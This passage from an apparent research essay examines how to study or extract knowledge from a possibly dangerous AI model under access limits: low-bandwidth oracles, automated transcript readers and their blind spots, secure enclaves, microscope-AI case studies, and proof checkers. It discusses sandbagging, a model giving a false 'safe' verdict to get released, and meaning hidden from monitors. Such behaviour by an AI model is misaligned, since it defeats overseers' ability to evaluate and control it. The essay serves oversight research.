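Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a low-bandwidth oracle relies on the same kind of limit. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong's version must choose from a small set of answers, which leaves it little room to compose a manipulative message.

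A low limit doesn't rule out manipulation, because the harm depends on what people do with the answer. If a developer will release a model as soon as the verdict is "safe", one false bit is enough to get an unsafe model released. A sandbagging model misleads its evaluators with just a low exam score. Short answers are therefore best suited to decisions that people can easily reverse, such as which of ten features to study next.

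Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence on how influence falls as text gets shorter. In one condition, they limited the AI to human speed and length, so it sent messages of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits erased its lead over debaters who had trained against it, but it still moved opinion by about 10 points, compared with about 14 without the limits. Cutting each message by four fifths therefore removed less than a third of the effect. By the one-bit-per-letter estimate, the AI still wrote around 2,000 bits in each of these short conversations, so the experiment provides little evidence about reports of 10 bits.

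### Checking the automated reader

Except for simple code, all these substitutes rely on a trained model to do the reading, and someone has to check that model. Researchers would normally do this by reading some of the same transcripts and comparing their readings with the model's, but the ban forbids it. A model weaker than the dangerous one may miss a subtle plan or obey instructions hidden in the text, and an equally capable model may be no more trustworthy than the one it reads.

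One remedy is to plant transcripts with known answers, as Tamkin and colleagues did with their synthetic conversations. If the reader catches all 300 planted cases of sabotage, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate on such cases below 1%. METR did something similar in the Anthropic pilot, where it relied on Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would take a person. To check the estimates, METR compared them with times recorded in an earlier study and found a correlation.

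This remedy is limited because a reader can do well on practice text and badly on real text, as the trouble with WildChat shows. A team could make its planted cases more realistic by having the dangerous model write them. A program would prompt the model to put a deliberate error in half of its answers, record which half, and test whether the reader can tell them apart, so no person would have to read the answers. However, errors that a model makes on request may be easier to spot than errors it hides without being asked.

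Using several readers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three readers misses 10% of harmful transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same transcript only 0.1% of the time. But suppose all three readers miss the same 4% of harmful transcripts, perhaps because the model hid its meaning in a way none of them recognises. Even if each still misses 10% overall, all three now miss about 4%, which is 40 times as many. Readers trained on much the same web text probably share some blind spots like this.

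Comparing two readers' lists also gives an estimate of how many harmful transcripts both missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. If reader A finds 80 harmful transcripts, reader B finds 75, and 60 are on both lists, then B found three quarters of A's cases. If B also found three quarters of all harmful transcripts, the total is 75 / 0.75 = 100. The two lists contain 95 different transcripts, so both readers missed about five. This assumes that neither reader raises false alarms and that their mistakes are independent. If they tend to miss the same transcripts, the estimate is too low.

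The third remedy is to let people read a small sample under special conditions. A program should draw the sample at random, because a reader that chose it could leave out its own mistakes. If people read 100 of 10,000 transcripts and agree with the reader on all of them, its error rate is probably below 3%. This check is useful for catching common errors, but it can easily miss rare ones.

The conditions can reduce the risk to human readers. Specialists can read the transcripts on subjects where they already know the dangerous material. Someone other than the readers can decide what happens to the model, and the readers can report only whether they agree with the automated reader. A waiting period before any decision may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

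Reading a sample breaks the strict form of the ban, but it is the only one of the three remedies that compares the reader's judgement with a person's on what the model actually wrote. A developer that can allow any human reading should use it for this comparison.

### Secure enclaves

Someone also has to enforce the ban, because whoever administers the computer can usually open its files. In the Anthropic pilot, the outside groups never had access to the conversations because everything ran on Anthropic's servers and staff reviewed any data that left them, an arrangement that works if everyone trusts the staff.

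A secure enclave replaces some of that trust with hardware. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't normally read it. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the program it is running, which outsiders can check against the program they approved.

To study a dangerous model this way, the developer and the researchers would first agree on a program and the exact form of its results, such as one accuracy figure and 20 counts. The developer would load the encrypted weights, and the researchers would load their test questions. The enclave would then run the model, score its answers, delete the text and release only the 21 numbers. The parties could instead agree to keep the text encrypted and open it later if they all consented, which would let them settle a dispute about the scoring.

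An enclave could let evaluators run any process on a model without being able to copy its weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call this de facto white-box access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. Probing and patching would be possible inside the enclave. Charnock and colleagues think such privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. They also note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

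The hardware enforces whatever the parties agreed, including a bad agreement. If they agreed to release a free-text summary, the enclave will release it even if it is manipulative. Error messages often quote the text that caused a crash, so the parties would have to replace them with numbered codes. A researcher who sees only "error 12" can't tell which answer broke her program, but she can avoid most such errors by first testing the program on a harmless model whose output she may read.

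## Extracting knowledge from a model under restrictions

Most of the methods described so far are for finding something wrong with a model. The aim of microscope AI is instead to learn about the world from what a model has learned. Four studies have tried something close to this, on chess, Alzheimer's disease, medical records and single cells. None was done under access restrictions, so whether a restricted team could repeat them depends on what access to the model each step required.

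### Chess plans from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who is winning. Its search program uses the network to explore continuations.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that probes can find many human chess concepts in the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, of slightly different strength, disagreed about the best move. In each position, the search supplied the line of play it preferred and some worse ones. They then looked for the sparsest list of weights v, other than all zeros, for which

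v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ holds the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a worse line. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) then (3, 1) for the preferred line, and (1, 1) then (1, 2) for the worse line. The weights v = (1, 0) meet the condition, because they give the preferred line scores of 2 and 3 and the worse line scores of 1 and 1. The direction v then represents something that the preferred line has more of after every move, such as well-placed pieces.

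Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first tested whether another player could learn each concept. Schut and colleagues took an early snapshot of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter removed 27.1% of the remainder, because activations from human games could describe those concepts about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

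Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The concepts had no names, and nobody explained them to the grandmasters.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
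| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters together solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after, where a puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so some of the gain may come from learning to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think players at this level already look for unusual ideas.

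In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Grandmasters know every element of this plan, but the combination surprised them. These plans are probably the clearest example so far of something new that people have learned from a network's internals.

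The study would also have broken most of the restrictions. In chess, the equivalent of generating text is feeding the network positions that its own moves have led to. AlphaZero's search does this constantly and chooses each position based on earlier evaluations, so a ban on either generation or adaptive querying would stop it. The grandmasters also read raw output, since they learned by studying AlphaZero's lines. They did not ask follow-up questions, although Schut and colleagues suggest that future work could let players try their own moves against AlphaZero. AlphaZero also searches throughout its training, so a developer that had kept records of those searches could find concepts in them without running a new search.

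### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) comes much closer to what a restricted team could do. It examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical tags attached to it (methylation). Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many from dying cells. Prima Mente had used Pleiades' activations on such fragments to train a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

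To learn what the classifier relied on, Goodfire and Prima Mente first used probes to show that Pleiades' last layer encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment. They then used a sparse autoencoder and gradients to identify nine features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance, all of which tracked fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation. Researchers already used fragment length to look for cancer, but nobody had studied it systematically for Alzheimer's.

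The team then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They drew 100 random resamples of the patients and kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90 of them. They combined these 11 in a simple classifier with the same formula as a probe. They also built classifiers from older kinds of measurement and tested all the classifiers on 25 people from a separate study.

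| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

With only 25 people, the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could still change. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect damage to the nervous system in general. However, fragment length might reflect how laboratories collected the blood rather than the disease. Interpretability can show which signal a model uses, but not why that signal predicts the diagnosis. Goodfire presents the method as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, and that seems right.

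Pleiades can generate DNA sequences, but every step of this study used fixed inputs, and none required reading the model's generated output. The first results led the team to examine how Pleiades represents length, for which saved activations were enough. A tight query budget would be the main obstacle, because each blood sample contains millions of fragments and the autoencoder needed a large collection of activations. Once the team had its 11 measurements, it no longer needed access to Pleiades.

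### Medical scans and single cells

*Glyph* applies a similar method to more data. Three models turned abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients into activations, which sparse autoencoders split into 4,285 features. The researchers checked which features predicted diseases that doctors first recorded one to four years later, and 397 features passed a strict statistical test.

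Most of these findings were rediscoveries. For example, a feature for a scarred liver predicted liver cancer, and one for waste products in the blood predicted dialysis. Rediscoveries help check that the method works, but a team has to sort through many of them to find anything new. Of 4,463 links between a feature and a later disease, only 27% remained after adjusting for other features and for factors such as age and smoking.

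The most interesting exception is an imaging feature that predicted 96 of the 141 diseases in the study; 52 of those links remained after adjustment. The feature often appears in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but that does not explain its predictions. Nobody yet knows what it represents in the scans.

For 21 diseases, the researchers also compared their features with markers from published research. Adding ten features per disease raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.774. Dementia predictions did not improve.

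A restricted team could repeat almost all of this. Each scan went through the image model once, about 65,500 runs in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each label by comparing 20 examples that strongly activated the feature with 20 that didn't. Gemini's input was patients' data, not text from the models under study.

More runs were necessary for two models of gene activity in Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*. To interpret a feature, they took the 10 cells that activated it most and paired each with the three most similar cells that did not activate it at all. They then copied one gene's value at a time from the second cell to the first and measured how much the feature weakened. For a model that reads 1,200 genes, this takes

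10 × 3 × 1,200 = 36,000 runs per feature

For the other model, which reads 8,000 genes, it takes 240,000 runs. Researchers can choose the cells only after seeing which ones activate the feature, so they would need two lists of queries. Gradients could probably replace many of the runs.

An immunologist examined a sample of these features alongside individual neurons, without knowing which were which, and could interpret the features more often. But for nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor an automated search of known gene functions found an interpretation. The interpreted features matched known cell types and processes, so the study produced no new biology.

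| Study | Output the model had to generate | Queries that depended on earlier results | Runs | People read its output | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Lines of play | Throughout the search | Many per position | Yes | Probably |
| Alzheimer's | None | None needed | Probably millions | No | A new lead for Alzheimer's |
| *Glyph* | None | None needed | About 65,500 for the scans | No | Mostly rediscoveries, one unexplained pattern |
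| Single cells | None | One further round | 36,000 or 240,000 per feature | No | No |

### From specialised models to language models

The three biological studies suggest that microscope AI can work without generated output. But their models mostly learned from raw measurements, which may contain patterns nobody has described. A language model learns mostly from human writing, so people have already written down much of what it stores. *Glyph* hints at this difference. It used a general-purpose language model to process the radiologists' reports, and only 0.18% of the possible links between report features and later diseases passed the statistical test, compared with 4.65% for features from the scans.

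A language model could contain connections between facts that nobody has noticed. If one paper links a drug to a protein and another links that protein to a disease, the model may represent the drug and the disease as related, even if nobody has read both papers. Newer models also learn by trial and error on problems such as mathematics, so they may pick up methods nobody has written down, as AlphaZero did.

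A restricted team could look for such connections with fixed text. It might write the start of a sentence about which drug slows a certain disease, then measure how much that text raises the probability of each of 1,000 drug names. Each name needs one query with the text and one without, for a total of 2,000. The team could list the queries in advance, and people would see only a ranking. A laboratory could then test the top ten drugs. This is not strictly microscope AI, because it uses the model's output probabilities rather than its internals. It also can't find a drug that is missing from the list.

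### Stored knowledge and worked-out results

The ranking works only for knowledge that a model can use within a single forward pass. Many of the most valuable results take more than one pass to produce. A model's weights may store useful methods of proof without storing the proof of any new theorem, just as a person can know how to multiply without having memorized the product of two ten-digit numbers. The weights, the prompt and the random draws determine everything the model will write, but the proof still has to be worked out from them.

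AlphaZero has both kinds of knowledge. Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of its superhuman play: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They looked for the last two. Their first filter helped because it trained the early snapshot to match the moves the final network favours before any search. The concepts that passed the filter therefore affect the network's immediate judgement, even though the long lines the grandmasters studied came from search.

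Recent results in mathematics depend much more on reasoning. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results that an internal version of its Astra model had produced on ten problems. Each problem had been open for at least ten years, according to Quartz (2026). The tokens used to find all the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing OpenAI model. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, this would be an average of about 10 million tokens per problem.

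In October, OpenAI posted a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on about 9% of them.

These results would survive different restrictions than the biological results would. Most problems needed only one prompt, so a team could have written all the prompts in advance, and 4,000 queries is a small number. A cap on output length would have been a much bigger obstacle, and a ban on text generation would have prevented the results, because researchers can't run a proof through the model as fixed text before anyone has written it.

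Restricted teams could still get hints. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in a plane that lie exactly one unit apart. A restricted team could have given the model the conjecture and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. A much higher probability for "false" might have persuaded mathematicians to look for a counterexample, but they would have had to find it themselves.

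### What a proof checker lets people skip

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to working under a ban on reading raw output, because computers can check proofs written as code. About 45% of the October manuscripts (about 325) came with such code, according to the Xena Project (2026).

In Lean, a widely used proof checker, someone writes the theorem and its definitions in a formal language. The proof is code that justifies every step from accepted rules. A small core program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, regardless of how long the proof is, who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. People need to trust the core program and the basic rules, and to check that the formal theorem means what they intended.

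That last check matters because small changes in wording can make a theorem worthless. The claim that for every number n there is a number p that is larger than n and prime means that there are infinitely many primes. A slightly different claim is that for every n there is a number p such that, if p is larger than n, then p is prime. Anyone can prove this by choosing p = 0, which is never larger than n, so the condition about primes never applies. The checker would accept both proofs, and only a person who read the statement would notice that the second proof proves nothing about primes.

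People also have to check that the proof has no gaps, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step and fill it in later. Quartz notes that the ten proofs from August contain no such gaps. Their manuscript is 249 pages long, but the formal statements that people need to read are usually far shorter than the proofs.

Without a formal proof, people have to read the argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described a model's attempts at ten research problems and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A proof checker rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, unless the mistake is in the theorem's statement.

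A developer could use a proof checker to strictly limit what people receive from a model. Mathematicians would write 4,000 formal statements, the model would try to prove them inside a secure enclave, and people would learn only which statements it had proved. The report would carry at most 4,000 bits, one per statement, and the model could not persuade anyone with an elegant but false argument. But people would learn that a theorem is true without learning why, and the reasons are often what mathematicians want most. If the model also wrote the formal statements, someone would have to read them, and they are raw model output.

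Few other fields have an equivalent. A proof depends only on definitions and rules, all of which a computer can hold. Whether a drug works depends on what happens in people's bodies, which no program can establish from a written argument. Code falls in between. A formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something important.

When Lean can't check a claim, the nearest substitute is to test it on new data. The 25 people in the Alzheimer's study provided such a test, because the result did not depend on whether the idea came from a person or a network. These tests are slower and more expensive than running Lean, and they give a probability instead of a proof. Microscope AI needs them even with full access to the model, because a model can encode false claims as easily as true ones.

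### The case for microscopes

Hubinger (evhub) presents Olah's case partly as a complaint that most safety researchers, though worried about agents, have accepted that someone will build them. Olah points out that developers don't have to choose agents, even if agents are more competitive. Better interpretability tools, or a change in what the field values, could make microscopes a realistic alternative.

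A microscope also differs from an oracle, which people use for its answers. Training may have rewarded answers that sound good. Activations on a blood sample are not written for a reader, so it is much harder for a model to use them to persuade the person studying them. The model could still mislead people, but only through a statistical pattern that holds up in new patients.

Olah compares looking at a network's representations to looking through a telescope. People learn something about the telescope, but what they learn about the stars is the remarkable part. In his view, understanding a model requires understanding the data it works on. The Alzheimer's study fits this comparison well because its main result is a claim about DNA in blood rather than about the model, Pleiades.

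Human understanding is also enough for some purposes. A health agency choosing which three treatments to fund can spend months on the decision, and better knowledge would help it even if the AI never made a recommendation. This doesn't work for driving a car or answering a million customers a day, where decisions are too fast or too numerous for people.

The approach relies on the model only predicting, so developers would have to watch for signs of planning during training and stop if they found any. It may be impossible to separate prediction from planning cleanly. A model that predicts a strong chess player's next move has to work out what a strong move would be, which is a kind of planning.

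### Concepts that people may not have

Even perfect interpretability tools would be of little use if people couldn't understand what they revealed. Olah has a rough theory of how interpretability changes as models improve. In it, very simple models are easy to interpret, but slightly better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer again, up to about human level. Beyond that, he expects the concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien.

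Chess offers some evidence for the last part. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The uninterpreted half of the single-cell features and *Glyph*'s unexplained imaging pattern may be further examples, though they could also come from flaws in the autoencoders.

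But a network that stops using human concepts can still use ones that people could learn. The grandmasters got better at applying most of AlphaZero's concepts after seeing a handful of examples of each, with no verbal explanation. They were among the best players in the world, though, and Schut and colleagues suspect that such concepts can be taught only to experts at the edge of human knowledge. Teaching a model's concepts would be harder in fields without such experts, or without a quick way to check an answer.

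Hubinger thinks people with AI assistance might be able to keep up with stronger models. If a model is too dangerous to use, the assistant would have to be another model that people trust. If the assistant were much weaker than the dangerous model, it might not understand that model's concepts either.

### Inspection may be far slower than asking

Olah thinks people could in principle translate a whole network into code they can understand, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Reading just the labels of the 16 million features in OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, at one minute each, would take one person about 133 years of full-time work. Astra found its ten mathematical results for about $200 each.

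However, people don't need to read everything. The Alzheimer's team needed nine features, which it selected automatically using gradients, and *Glyph* used a separate model for labelling. Speed also matters less when a developer has ruled out text generation, because the alternative to slow inspection is learning nothing.

That reply works for a single developer but not for several in competition. A rival that lets its model write will quickly get worked-out results that inspection can't reach. Hubinger's suggestion that the leading group could stay with microscopes for some time depends on that group having a long lead. The mathematics results make the suggestion less plausible than it was in 2019, because they show how much a developer gives up by not letting its model reason.

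### Dangerous knowledge

A tool that reveals what a model has learned about disease could also reveal how to cause disease. None of the restrictions on running the model prevents this, since its activations as it processes published virology papers might contain a connection that the papers don't make. Better interpretability could also help developers build more capable AI. Olah accepts that risk, arguing that interpretability will speed up AI substantially only if designing models by understanding them works better than automated trial and error. In that case, he expects the gain in safety to outweigh the harm.

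A team has more control over what it extracts by inspecting a model than over what it would get by letting the model write freely. If it runs only data from blood samples through the model, it will mostly learn about blood. The features that current tools find also tend to identify a topic or a signal rather than provide instructions. But this second protection exists because the tools are weak, and tools good enough to reveal how to cure a disease could probably also reveal how to spread it.

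Reviewers can examine a finding before anyone outside the team sees it. Reviewing 11 measurements is easier than reviewing thousands of pages of generated text, provided the reviewers understand what the finding means. Once the team publishes a finding, anyone can copy it, and the developer can't withdraw it by switching off the model.
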